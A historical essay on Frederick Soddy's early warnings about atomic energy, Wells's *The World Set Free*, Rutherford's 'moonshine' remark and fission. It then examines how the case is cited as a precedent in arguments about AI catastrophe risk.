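# Frederick Soddy's early forecast of atomic energy and its use as a precedent for warnings about AI

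## When Soddy warned of weapons, and what H. G. Wells added

Frederick Soddy (1877–1956) was an English chemist who studied radioactive elements such as radium, a metal that gives out energy continuously as its atoms break up. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a popular book based on lectures he had given in Glasgow the year before, he argued that matter holds a vast store of energy that people might one day control. He called it the internal energy of matter, and scientists now call it nuclear energy. H. G. Wells drew on the book for *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel about a war fought with "atomic bombs". Some writers now cite the case as a reason to take early warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) seriously.

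Soddy made his two best-known remarks about atomic weapons outside the 1909 book. He made the first to military engineers in January 1904 and the second to a branch of the Independent Labour Party in Aberdeen in November 1915. The remarks describe rather different dangers, and only the second came with a plea to do something about it, but popular accounts tend to merge them into one prophecy. Wells's novel and an article by Soddy on the world's fuel supply appeared between the two, so anyone crediting Soddy with foresight has to work out how much of it was his own.

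### The exploding planet, 1903 and 1904

In 1903 Soddy was 25 and had just worked out, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that radioactive decay is the spontaneous break-up of atoms, which Soddy called disintegration. That year he described the planet as a store of explosives awaiting a detonator. It was reasonable to infer that such a store of energy existed. Richard Sclove's *From Alchemy to Atomic War* (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 1989) reports that Soddy and Rutherford became convinced that spring that the energy of decay comes from inside the atom, and that elements which show no radioactivity probably hold comparable amounts. At about the same time, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde concluded from their measurements that disintegration releases a million times more energy than an equal weight of any known explosive.

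The detonator could set off a planet only if atoms that broke up made their neighbours break up too, so that disintegration spread through ordinary rock. Nobody had seen this happen. Radioactive atoms decayed at the same steady rate whatever anyone did to them, which was, if anything, evidence against the idea.

In January 1904, Soddy lectured to the Corps of Royal Engineers at Chatham. He told them that all heavy matter probably holds about as much energy as radium does, bound up in the atom's structure, and that this energy would shape the world's destiny if people could tap and control it. He said that nature jealously regulates the output of this store, and that the man who put his hand on the lever would possess "a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose". The wording that circulates today, for instance on Today in Science History's *Frederick Soddy Quotes*, comes through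 Rodney Carlisle's 2004 reference book on inventions.

The Chatham sentence involves a person with a choice, whereas the detonator of 1903 needed nobody's ill will. But it depends on a very uncertain condition, and Soddy does not seem to have worried much about it. The historian Richard Rhodes quotes his reassurance that our existence proves no such release has ever happened, and that this is the best guarantee that it never will. The argument is poor, since nature had never made dynamite either, but it suggests that Soddy meant the Chatham sentence more as a rhetorical flourish than as a warning.

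Soddy's warning about weapons was also a fashionable rhetorical flourish. In February 1904 a New Zealand newspaper ran an item headed *Radium in War*, with a subheading about blowing up arsenals from a great distance. It also reported Pierre Curie's view that radium's great field would be medicine rather than warfare. Exploding a distant arsenal is different from releasing the energy of the atom, but Soddy was not alone that winter in connecting radium with weapons.

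The fear of a planet-wide explosion long outlasted the physics of 1903. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in a memoir that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not give him a final answer on whether scientists could control nuclear fission with certainty or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Speer's account that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of Earth becoming a glowing star under his rule. At the first American bomb test, in July 1945, people were still joking about the bomb igniting the atmosphere, and one observer, stunned by the length of the flash, briefly thought it had. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote an explanation of why no detonation on Earth was likely to start a runaway fusion reaction in the air.

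The warning that the planet could explode was a false alarm, which matters when the case is used as a precedent. Taken literally, the 1904 sentence forecasts that false danger as well as a real one, and it looks prescient only if the reader ignores the part about the Earth's destruction.

### Coal and wheat, 1912

Eight years later, in the *Scientia* article *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, Soddy (1912) presented artificial transmutation, the deliberate conversion of one element into another, as the way to an almost inexhaustible supply of energy. He assumed that heavy elements hold more internal energy than light ones. If so, making gold out of silver would take energy worth more than the gold. A modern alchemist would instead turn gold into silver for the energy released, and the silver would matter about as much as the ash from a furnace.

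Soddy estimated that one ton of uranium or thorium could do the work of a million tons of coal if chemists could speed up its decay. Makers of gas mantles already used several hundred tons of thorium a year.

Soddy worried that the world would use up its coal before anyone learned to release atomic energy. The chemist William Crookes had predicted a wheat famine, because wheat needs nitrogen in a combined form and the Chilean deposits that supplied it would run out. Industry had responded by combining nitrogen from the air, using power from Norwegian waterfalls or from coal. Soddy took this as a warning, because the new process still consumed energy and science cannot create any. He thought the modern world was using up an inherited supply of energy, and he called it "pernicious" to believe that some genius would find a substitute for coal when the time came.

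The nitrogen example is worth remembering, because three years later he used the same chemistry to make a much darker point.

### What Wells took and what he invented

Wells read Soddy's 1909 book on holiday in Switzerland in the summer of 1913 and published *The World Set Free* the following year. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's book rather than to Soddy himself, and said that the story "owes long passages to the eleventh chapter of that book". The novel's prelude follows Soddy closely. In it, a Professor Rufus lectures on radium in Edinburgh, as Soddy had done in Glasgow in 1908. Soddy had shown his audience a pound of uranium oxide in a bottle and told them that it contained the energy of at least 160 tons of coal. Rufus holds up a bottle containing about fourteen ounces of uranium and gives the same figure. Soddy had imagined people who could transform a desert continent, thaw the poles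 and make the world "one smiling Garden of Eden", and Rufus likewise sees "the desert continents transformed" and "the whole world once more Eden".

Rufus mentions destruction only in passing. He says that if he could release the energy in the bottle on command, it would blow the room to fragments, and that a man might one day carry enough in his hand to fight a fleet of battleships, but he then returns to the use of that energy to light cities.

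In Wells's invented plot, a chemist called Holsten sets off atomic disintegration in a speck of bismuth in 1933. The bismuth explodes into an intensely radioactive gas, which decays over seven days and leaves gold. Holsten suffers only a blistered chest and an injured finger. The next day he walks among the Sunday crowds on Hampstead Heath and feels like an imbecile who has given "a box full of loaded revolvers" to a crèche. That evening he wonders whether he should publish at all, or whether a secret association of wise men should keep the work until the world is more ready for it. Wells gave his fictional discoverer these doubts before Soddy said, in 1915, that he hoped for a delay.

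Another twenty years pass before anyone puts Holsten's discovery to striking practical use. Atomic engines come well before atomic bombs and cause industrial accidents and economic and social upheaval. War breaks out in the late 1950s. Aircraft drop black spheres filled with "Carolinum", a fictional heavy element, and by Sclove's count the bombs destroy more than two hundred major cities.

Each of Wells's bombs keeps exploding, with slowly falling strength, and leaves a radioactive volcano that nobody can live near for decades. Erik Strub's *Soddy, Wells und die Atombombe* (2005), an article for the German *Physik Journal*, compared the novel with the science of its day and found that Wells had mostly extended what chemists already knew. The known radioactive elements were among the heaviest, and the periodic table had few gaps left among the light ones, so it was natural to guess that an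 undiscovered element might be heavier than uranium and less stable still. The continuing explosion likewise looks like ordinary radioactive decay at a faster rate. But Wells made up the means of speeding up the decay, and neither he nor Soddy had any idea how to do that.

Wells quietly reduces the scale of the danger. A Carolinum bomb ruins a city, but its reaction doesn't spread through the surrounding rock, so the danger to the planet depends on how many bombs governments are willing to drop.

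At the end of the novel, the war shocks the survivors into forming a world government. Some retellings wrongly say that the Earth is destroyed. Strub describes the government's main task as controlling the material for making more bombs. Sclove calls the book "fundamentally optimistic", and the title fits that reading, since the bombs set the world free from the rivalry of states, though with terrible destruction. When a real war began in August 1914, Wells felt vindicated, and for a time he promoted the war as "The War That Will End War".

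Scientific American's review of the novel, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), described the bomb as "a creation of Mr. Wells" that Soddy's 1909 book might have inspired. That seems fair to both books, but it leaves out the Chatham lecture, in which Soddy had already used the words "weapon" and "atom" close together. There is no sign that the reviewer knew of the lecture.

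### Aberdeen, November 1915

Soddy moved to a chair at the University of Aberdeen shortly before the war, which emptied the university of students and turned its laboratories over to war work. On 17 November 1915 he gave a talk to the local branch of the Independent Labour Party titled "Physical Force: Man's Servant or His Master?" He later printed the text with his other Aberdeen addresses in *Science and Life* (Soddy, 1920), so the wording is not in doubt.

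Most of the address explains energy to people without scientific training. Soddy told them that the decay of radioactive elements gives out nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had ever got from the same weight of matter. Nobody could yet release this energy at will. Learning how might take "many years, possibly even centuries", but he had no doubt that someone would eventually succeed. He thought an immediate discovery was unlikely though not impossible, and he hoped it would not come until people clearly understood what it involved.

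Soddy calculated that a pound of such material would yield the energy of about 150 tons of coal. "How splendid!" he said. But it could instead do the work of 150 tons of dynamite, and he added, "Ah! there's the rub." He asked his listeners to imagine the war then being fought if someone had already discovered such an explosive. The discovery might come tomorrow, he said, in time for the next generation to use it or be destroyed by it.

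The weapon Soddy describes here is smaller than the one he imagined in 1904, which could destroy the Earth. It is an explosive, a pound of which could do the damage of 150 tons of dynamite, in the hands of governments that are already killing people with ordinary explosives. The claim is more modest and, for that reason, much more alarming. It also depends on fewer assumptions about the physics, since the explosive doesn't have to set off anything around it.

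Soddy next rejected the idea that a terrible enough weapon would end war. He observed that science had not made war impossible, as some people had thought it had, and concluded that no later discovery, "however world-shattering", would do so unaided. He also dismissed the theory that trade and credit would keep the peace, comparing it to relying on a cobweb to stop a tiger.

This argument is not conclusive. High explosive deterred no one in 1914, but something a hundred thousand times stronger might. Soddy partly conceded this a few lines later, when he allowed that the growing horror and certain ruin of war must make it less frequent. But he denied that anyone could rely on weapons alone to prevent war.

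His remedy was modest, even a little disappointing. He wanted his audience to stop talking about war in general and ask how to prevent wars like the one then under way, between nations that had recently been friends. He did not call for controls on research or materials. He left what he called the racial causes of war to later generations, reasoning that a doctor does not refuse to treat consumption because leprosy is incurable.

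In 1912 Soddy had presented the nitrogen process, used to make fertiliser, as industry's answer to the threat of famine. Within three years he was arguing that Germany, cut off from most outside supplies, had needed the process to make explosives and could not have hoped to win the war before its chemists had perfected it.

Soddy spoke even more bluntly to another Aberdeen audience that year, the Workers' Educational Association. He told its members that nobody could pretend control of atomic energy would be a blessing at the present stage of human development. He said the human race was "not yet fit to be trusted" even with the powers that science had already given it.

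### Did the war change his mind?

Sclove's article centers on Soddy's change from "prognosticator of Utopia to prophet of atomic Armageddon", which Sclove attributes to the First World War and Wells's novel. Before that, he argues, Soddy was a technological optimist who assumed that atomic power would bring abundance once scientists knew how to release it.

Before Soddy's outlook changed, visits to the household of his father-in-law, the industrial chemist George Beilby, had drawn him into politics, and he had come to support women's suffrage and Irish home rule. Glasgow before the war was also full of labour unrest. In 1913 Soddy gave the *New York Times* his usual vision of an atomic Eden, but Sclove detects some unease in it. Wells's novel then gave him a picture of atomic war. A history professor had told Soddy in 1900 that there would never be another war, while Wells had written that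 people would go on fighting with whatever they had. The outbreak of war in August 1914 supported Wells's view, and Soddy came to accept the novel's picture of war but not its happy ending.

Soddy's statements of 1903 and 1904 show that he knew atomic energy could be a weapon well before Wells's novel appeared. He had said so to soldiers ten years earlier. In the 1909 book he also speculated about a lost race that had mastered transmutation and then ruined itself by "a single mistake". Sclove allows that Soddy may have begun to worry before he read Wells, and credits the novel with giving Soddy vivid and concrete images.

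The war may have converted Soddy, but he was still speaking hopefully about atomic energy nine months into it. In May 1915, six months before the Aberdeen address, he gave two lectures at the Royal Institution in London, where he said that control of atomic energy could provide anyone who wanted it with "a private sun of his own".

Thaddeus Trenn (1979), in *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach*, found that energy was the concern behind all of Soddy's scattered interests, from radiochemistry to monetary reform. On this reading, the coal article and the Aberdeen address belong together, and there is no need to suppose that Soddy changed his mind. Someone who believes that energy governs the fate of societies will worry both about having too little of it and about a great deal of it falling into the wrong hands.

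Soddy may simply have suited his remarks to his audiences, discussing weapons with engineers, fuel with the readers of *Scientia* and war with the Labour Party. That could explain some of the difference between 1904 and 1912, but not why he repeated the message after 1915 to people who had not come to hear it. At the Nobel banquet in December 1922, he told the scientific establishment that he wished to "acknowledge and accept my own share of responsibility and blame" for the catastrophe.

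These dates best fit the reading that Soddy saw the possibility of a weapon early but treated it as a social danger only in 1915. He used the weapon in 1904 to illustrate how much energy there was, and by 1915 he saw it as a reason to hope that the discovery would not come yet, and argued why nations would use it. Judging by the address, the war caused most of this change, since the text is full of explosives, nitrogen and Germany and never mentions Wells. The novel's influence is harder to establish. Soddy read and praised it, and his 1915 explosive is closer in scale to a Carolinum bomb than to the lever that could destroy the Earth, but he could have worked out that scale from his own figures for uranium and coal.

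Soddy himself dated the change to the First World War. In the week after Japan's surrender in 1945, he wrote that during that earlier war he had "frequently expressed the fervent hope" that the discovery would not come before nations had learned to use science for creative ends. The Aberdeen text supports his account, which is useful because people's later recollections of their own warnings are not always reliable.

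## How the forecast compares with what happened

Between 1903 and 1915 Soddy made several claims about atomic energy. He was right that atoms contained energy that people would one day release, but wrong about how they would do it. He never committed to a date for its release.

| Claim | What Soddy held | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The energy exists | Heavy atoms hold an enormous store (from 1903) | They do | Right |
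| Which elements hold most | Heavy elements hold more than light ones (1912) | Splitting the heaviest nuclei releases energy, but so does fusing the lightest | Half right |
| How much | A pound of uranium matches 1,030 tons of coal (1909), 446 (1912) or 150 (1915) | Just over 300 tons by natural decay, about 1,200 by fission | Within a factor of four for decay |
| Whether people would control it | Yes, eventually (1909 and 1915) | The first reactor ran in December 1942 | Right |
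| By what method | Faster decay (1909 and 1912) | Fission with a chain reaction | Wrong |
| When | "Far off" (1909); perhaps centuries, perhaps tomorrow (1915) | 27 years after the 1915 address | Too vague to score |
| For what use | Abundance (1909); war, if it came too soon (1915) | Bombs in 1945, power stations in the 1950s | 1915 did better than 1909 |

### Which elements, and by what route

Better measurements of atomic weight soon contradicted the assumption Soddy had made in 1912 about heavy and light elements. In *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists received the discovery of fission, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) recount that the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars stay hot by building helium out of hydrogen. Four hydrogen atoms, each of weight 1.008, weigh 4.032 in total, while a helium atom weighs 4, so about 0.8 per cent of the mass turns into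 energy. Fission of uranium converts only about 0.09 per cent, so hydrogen releases much more energy than the same weight of uranium. Elements in the middle of the range, such as iron, release no energy by fusion or fission.

In 1930 Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, accused Soddy of having raised "the hobgoblin of dangerous quantities of available subatomic energies". He argued that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and that they make up less than one per cent of all matter. This was a fair objection to Soddy's 1904 Chatham lecture, which credited all heavy matter with about as much energy as radium. But Millikan also concluded that people could never do the planet titanic damage. As Badash and colleagues point out, he ignored fusion and forgot that one per cent of the Earth's crust is a very large amount of material.

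Soddy was less accurate about the method. Sclove reports that in 1906 Soddy reasoned that chemists could already observe the process in nature, so only "the familiar sequence of imitation, improvement, and control" remained. Nobody has found a practical way to speed up the decay of uranium, and reactors do not depend on one.

Soddy deserves only a little credit for forecasting artificial transmutation, although fission does turn uranium into other elements. Rutherford transmuted nitrogen in 1919, but for the next twenty years no artificial transmutation produced useful power, because physicists lacked a reaction that keeps itself going. Soddy had observed in 1904 that a radioactive atom, unlike a particle of chemical explosive, does not set off its neighbours when it breaks up. He had therefore identified the obstacle, but he did not know how to overcome it.

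### The energy in a pound of uranium

Soddy's estimates fell by a factor of seven in six years. In 1909 he equated a pound of uranium with about 1,030 tons of coal. In 1912 he equated a ton of uranium with a million tons of coal, or 446 tons a pound, and in 1915 he put the figure at 150 tons a pound. Wells's fictional professor has a bottle containing fourteen ounces of metal, equivalent to 160 tons of coal, or 183 tons a pound. Wells's figure probably comes from a revised edition of Soddy's book, which he read in 1913. Soddy (1922), in *The Interpretation of Radium and the Structure of the Atom*, dates the third edition to October 1912.

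By modern figures, complete fission of a pound of uranium releases as much energy as burning about 1,200 long tons of coal. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Niels Bohr Announces the Discovery of Fission* gives the energy of each fission as 200 million electron volts, which is 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A pound of uranium contains about 1.15 × 10²⁴ atoms, so it would release 3.7 × 10¹³ joules. Coal at 30 megajoules per kilogram yields 3.05 × 10¹⁰ joules per long ton (2,240 pounds). A uranium atom that decays naturally all the way to lead releases only about 52 million electron volts in total, so the complete decay of a pound equals roughly 310 tons of coal.

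Soddy's figure of 1,030 tons is close to the fission value of 1,200 only by coincidence, because he was estimating the energy of radioactive decay. In *The Interpretation of Radium*, Soddy (1909) calculated his total from the average life of a radium atom and the energy of its complete disintegration. He did not consider a nucleus splitting in two, which nobody had yet imagined. The correct figure for decay was about 310 tons, so his estimate was more than three times too high. His revisions then moved away from the fission value. His later figures may have settled where they did because he was counting only radium and its short-lived products, which gives about 175 tons and leaves out the rest of the uranium series.

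Soddy's 1915 comparison with dynamite was much too low. He treated 150 tons of coal and 150 tons of dynamite as interchangeable, although burning coal releases several times as much energy as the same weight of dynamite. Complete fission of a pound of uranium releases as much energy as roughly 9,000 tons of TNT, so the weapon he asked his Aberdeen audience to imagine was about a fiftieth as powerful, pound for pound, as the real one.

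### Rutherford's "moonshine", September 1933

In 1932 Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge produced two results that revived talk of atomic power. James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle that can reach a nucleus easily because it carries no electric charge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium and split it into helium nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but according to a figure Rutherford gave in 1936, only one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Even with protons accelerated through only 20,000 volts, the process used over 100,000 times as much energy as it released.

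Rutherford gave his opinion of such schemes to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and the press printed several versions of it. Cartwright (2024), in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*, quotes the next day's London *Times*, in which Rutherford calls the process "very poor and inefficient" and dismisses as "moonshine" any hope of getting power by transforming atoms. Badash and colleagues, citing the New York papers, quote a version in which he limits his opinion to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

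Reports soon omitted the qualification. *Nature*'s account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), dismissed hopes of power from transmutation as "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a press cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. It also said the atom split into "at least eighty constituents", apparently a garbled reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements.

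The *Times* version opens by referring to "these processes" and the energy that the proton supplies, though it does not include the words "at present". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, defends the remark on the ground that it was about those processes, and compares proton bombardment to making antimatter at CERN to run an engine.

Rutherford's remark, read with its limits, is compatible with Soddy's own caution. Soddy's 1909 book said there was "no hint of how even to begin the quest". There was still no working method in September 1933, so it is too simple to say that Soddy was right and Rutherford was wrong. They differed about the long run. Soddy had no doubt that the quest would succeed, while Rutherford found the speculation irritating.

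Rutherford did not entirely rule out the release of atomic energy. In February 1916, three months after Soddy's Aberdeen address, he too said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until mankind could live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes the same fear. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. In a lecture of January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if anyone could produce them with little energy.

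The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, goes further and suggests that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible weapon. His approach to Hankey fits that theory, but a private letter of 1922 is harder to reconcile with it. With no public to mislead, Rutherford still told an old friend not to worry about atomic disintegration and added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." He may have changed his mind later, but the simpler explanation is that he doubted the known methods and kept an open mind about neutrons.

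Other experts grew more doubtful in the years before the discovery. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant usable energy seemed. In January 1939 a US government report still classed atomic energy as possible but "unattainable practically".

### Szilard, Wells and the secret patent

Rutherford's remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring. According to *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, Szilard thought of a way to release atomic energy while crossing Southampton Row in London on 12 September 1933. If an element gave out two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction, with one neutron leading to two, two to four and so on.

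In his recollections, Szilard dates his idea only to the autumn of 1933. Badash and colleagues give a less dramatic sequence of events, in which he first took Rutherford a scheme based on alpha particles and protons. Rutherford knew it was hopeless, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office." The rejection may have led him to consider neutrons.

A letter from the time records Szilard's interest in Wells's novel, whereas stories about novels inspiring scientists usually rest on memory. Szilard's correspondence with the General Electric Company (1934) includes a note he sent to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of the firm, on 17 March 1934 with a copy of the novel. Szilard recommended the opening paragraphs of the chapter on the new source of energy and warned that the rest was rather boring. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he had reason to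 believe that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. He said the physicists had conclusive arguments against new sources of energy at present, but he was not sure that they weren't missing the point.

The letter shows that Szilard was thinking about Wells within months of conceiving the chain reaction, but it concerns industrial power and does not mention bombs. Szilard filed his first patent application in the spring of 1934 and later assigned the chain reaction patent to the British Admiralty to prevent its publication. We have to rely on his later statements to link this secrecy to the novel. In the recollection that Cartwright quotes, he says he understood what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". The letter makes this plausible, though as a refugee from Hitler he would probably have thought about weapons without reading the novel.

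The company's laboratories turned down a related patent, for making artificial radium, as neither new nor practical. They thought the process would take 10¹³ particles to make one useful atom, and Szilard replied that they were wrong by a factor of at least ten million. In October 1934 the laboratories apologised for misattributing a discovery but did not change their decision.

Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no element that could sustain one. He had hoped, wrongly, that beryllium would work, and later turned to indium. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

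### Fission and the bomb

That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, worked out the explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. The neutron makes the nucleus wobble like a drop of liquid until it stretches and snaps in two, and the electric repulsion between the pieces drives them apart.

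Badash and colleagues argue that scientists had discounted forecasts of atomic energy because nobody was ready to believe that an atom could break into large pieces. This is almost true, but Cartwright points out that the chemist Ida Noddack suggested such a breakup in 1934 to explain Enrico Fermi's experiments on uranium. Nobody found the pieces until 1938.

When Szilard read the German paper in January 1939, he cabled London with a request to disregard his letter about the patent. By April, teams in Paris and New York had measured between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look possible. A bomb still seemed remote because it needed the rare isotope uranium-235, and Bohr thought that separating enough of it would take the entire efforts of a country. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would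 be enough for a bomb. Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month.

### What the warnings achieved

By the time fission was discovered, the public had been hearing about atomic explosives for 35 years. Physicists quickly recognised the danger. Philip Morrison, a graduate student at Berkeley in 1939, recalled his reaction to the news in one word, "Bombs." That spring, newspapers speculated about explosions that would leave craters miles wide.

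This awareness had very little effect. Badash and colleagues searched letters, notebooks and the press of 1939 for moral or ethical opposition to the research or its uses, and found no significant amount. When the American Physical Society debated in April whether a bomb was feasible, nobody on record questioned whether physicists should build one. Badash and colleagues list scientists who declined to work on weapons, but none of these cases dates from 1939, and most come from 1942 or later.

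They offer several reasons. Most physicists thought that a bomb, if it could be made at all, would be built by the next generation. Their training discouraged speculation beyond the data, and the threat from Germany made refusal look irresponsible. The four decades of earlier discussion had not helped much either, since in the authors' judgement it was not "especially innovative or profound". Soddy and the others had made the idea of an atomic weapon familiar but left no plan for what to do when one became possible.

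By then, Soddy was poorly placed to press the matter. According to Sclove, his public credibility suffered as he moved from chemistry to unorthodox theories of money in the 1920s and 1930s, and those theories received only sporadic attention. Even a more respected Soddy probably wouldn't have changed much. Rutherford was highly respected, and in 1936 he proposed a government "Prevision Committee" to judge when a discovery might harm the public, but fission still caught physicists unprepared.

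Szilard is the clearest case of someone who acted on the warning. Around 1 February 1939 he asked Fermi to keep fission results secret from Germany, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" By March, Szilard and Teller had persuaded him, and the Americans asked their journal to delay publication. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its neutron measurements anyway. Its second paper, published on 22 April, set off the British effort and prompted two Hamburg chemists to write to the German War Office two days later about an explosive. By the end of the month, officials in Berlin had decided to secure all the uranium in Germany.

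With secrecy gone, Szilard turned to getting the bomb first. He drafted the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Einstein asked for an official to keep the government in touch with the physicists and to help with uranium supplies and private funding. He raised no moral question about the weapon. Badash and colleagues think an American project was likely even without the letter.

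## How the case is used in arguments about AI

The most explicit recent use of Soddy in an argument about AI is *AI's 1930s moment*, which the online magazine UnHerd published on 18 June 2025. The author is almost certainly the science writer Tom Chivers, who wrote regularly for UnHerd in 2020 and 2021. The essay mentions a book the author wrote in 2019 about AI and the "rationalists", a community that was warning that AI could destroy the world. That fits *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which Science Focus' profile of Chivers lists as his first book.

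### Two experts and a layperson

Chivers asks his readers to imagine being educated laypeople with an interest in physics in the early 1930s. Soddy thinks atoms could release enough energy to power cities or blow them up. Rutherford calls the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". A layperson cannot check either man's physics, and can cite an eminent scientist for whichever view they already prefer. Chivers concludes that the right response was serious uncertainty, and that anyone uncertain whether a new technology could destroy the world should be "a bit scared".

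He then turns to three pioneers of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while Yann LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". Laypeople are again in no position to choose between them, so Chivers thinks they should again be scared. He expects that humanity will most likely survive and that AI's effects will be mostly good, but he disagrees with people who are sure there is no danger.

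This reasoning doesn't require Soddy to have been right. If uranium had turned out to release no spare neutrons, bombs would have been impossible, but a layperson in 1933 would have had the same evidence and the same reason to worry. Chivers tells his readers that Soddy was proved right, which makes the story more persuasive but doesn't strengthen the reasoning.

For the same reason, Chivers's historical errors do little to weaken his argument. He says Soddy argued in 1909 that splitting the nucleus might power cities or destroy them. But Rutherford did not propose the nucleus until 1911, and Soddy's 1909 book was about speeding up radioactive decay, mainly to create abundance. Soddy made his remarks about weapons in 1904 and 1915. Chivers also says the Earth is destroyed in Wells's novel, but it ends with what the University of Illinois Library's note on the manuscript calls a utopian world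 government.

A more serious problem is that Soddy and Rutherford disagreed less than Chivers suggests, since they differed mainly about the long run. Laypeople can also judge experts without checking their physics, by asking whether other specialists agree and whether the expert still works in the field. In 1933 both checks would have favoured Rutherford, since Soddy had spent years on unorthodox theories of money. This helps Chivers's argument, because a layperson following these sensible rules would have become too confident in Rutherford.

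But almost any alarm has the support of some eminent scientist, and "uncertain" might mean a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Chivers needs some idea of how likely a warning is to be true, and people often treat Soddy's successful forecast as a guide to that.

### Science fiction and false alarms

Soddy's case answers the complaint that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction. Chivers points out that people usually picture it as *The Terminator*, and that atomic bombs were literally science fiction in 1933. This one example refutes the rule that whatever sounds like science fiction is false, but it doesn't show that readers should ignore the resemblance. Wells also wrote about an invisible man and a Martian invasion, and a reader who dismissed all his inventions would have been right most of the time.

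It takes far more evidence to show that experts' early warnings tend to be right, because that requires counting the warnings that came to nothing. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that 5 per cent of new technologies are catastrophically dangerous, and that experts give early warning of 60 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 technologies, first with this false-alarm rate and then with a rate of 30 per cent.

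| | 10 per cent false alarms | 30 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies with a warning (out of 50) | 30 | 30 |
| Harmless technologies with a warning (out of 950) | 95 | 285 |
| All warnings | 125 | 315 |
| Chance that a given warning is right | 24 per cent | about 10 per cent |

A warning raises the probability of danger from 5 per cent to 24 per cent if experts are fairly careful, but only to about 10 per cent if they are more excitable. If they raised the alarm about 60 per cent of harmless technologies, as they do about dangerous ones, a warning would not change the probability. Soddy's warning is one of the 30 correct ones in both columns, so his success does not show which column is closer to the truth.

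Nobody knows the real rates, and they are hard to estimate from famous cases because of a selection effect: people remember the forecasts that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. People who cite Soddy as a prophet tend to leave out his false alarm about the planet exploding, along with his other speculations. *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (2016) quotes a passage from his 1909 book suggesting that matter breaks down in one part of a cosmic cycle and is rebuilt from waste energy in another. The same history describes the theory that radioactivity powers the Sun, which attracted much attention but was effectively abandoned by 1915. These were not warnings, but they give some sense of how many ideas about radioactivity failed while the forecast of atomic energy became famous.

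Several warnings are better evidence than one if they are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, two independent warnings would raise the probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 65 per cent. But Wells took his physics from Soddy, so his novel hardly counts as a second warning. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are not fully independent either, since the two come from the same field and draw on much of the same research.

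In 1989, before the current debate about AI, Sclove drew lessons from Soddy's case for technology assessment, the effort to judge the effects of new technologies in advance. He argued that Soddy's foresight depended on emotion and creativity as well as scientific knowledge. Emotion and creativity may well have helped Soddy imagine atomic war, but they presumably produce many false alarms too.

### Rutherford as a cautionary tale

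A better-known argument about AI draws on the same history but focuses on Rutherford's mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of catastrophe from AI, both cite the "moonshine" remark and Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, which supposedly came to him the next morning. They take the story as evidence that experts can miss a technology that is about to arrive. Ord thinks people may fairly doubt a technology when eminent scientists dismiss it, but should not stake their survival on the scientists being right.

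Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agreed with this conclusion but thought the examples behind it were less clear-cut than they looked. Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it seems. Aird also doubted the story that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The only evidence is Wright's own recollection in 1908, and he may just have been expressing frustration.

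In another example, Enrico Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When someone asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Aird suggested that Fermi's estimate might have been a good forecast, since events with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten.

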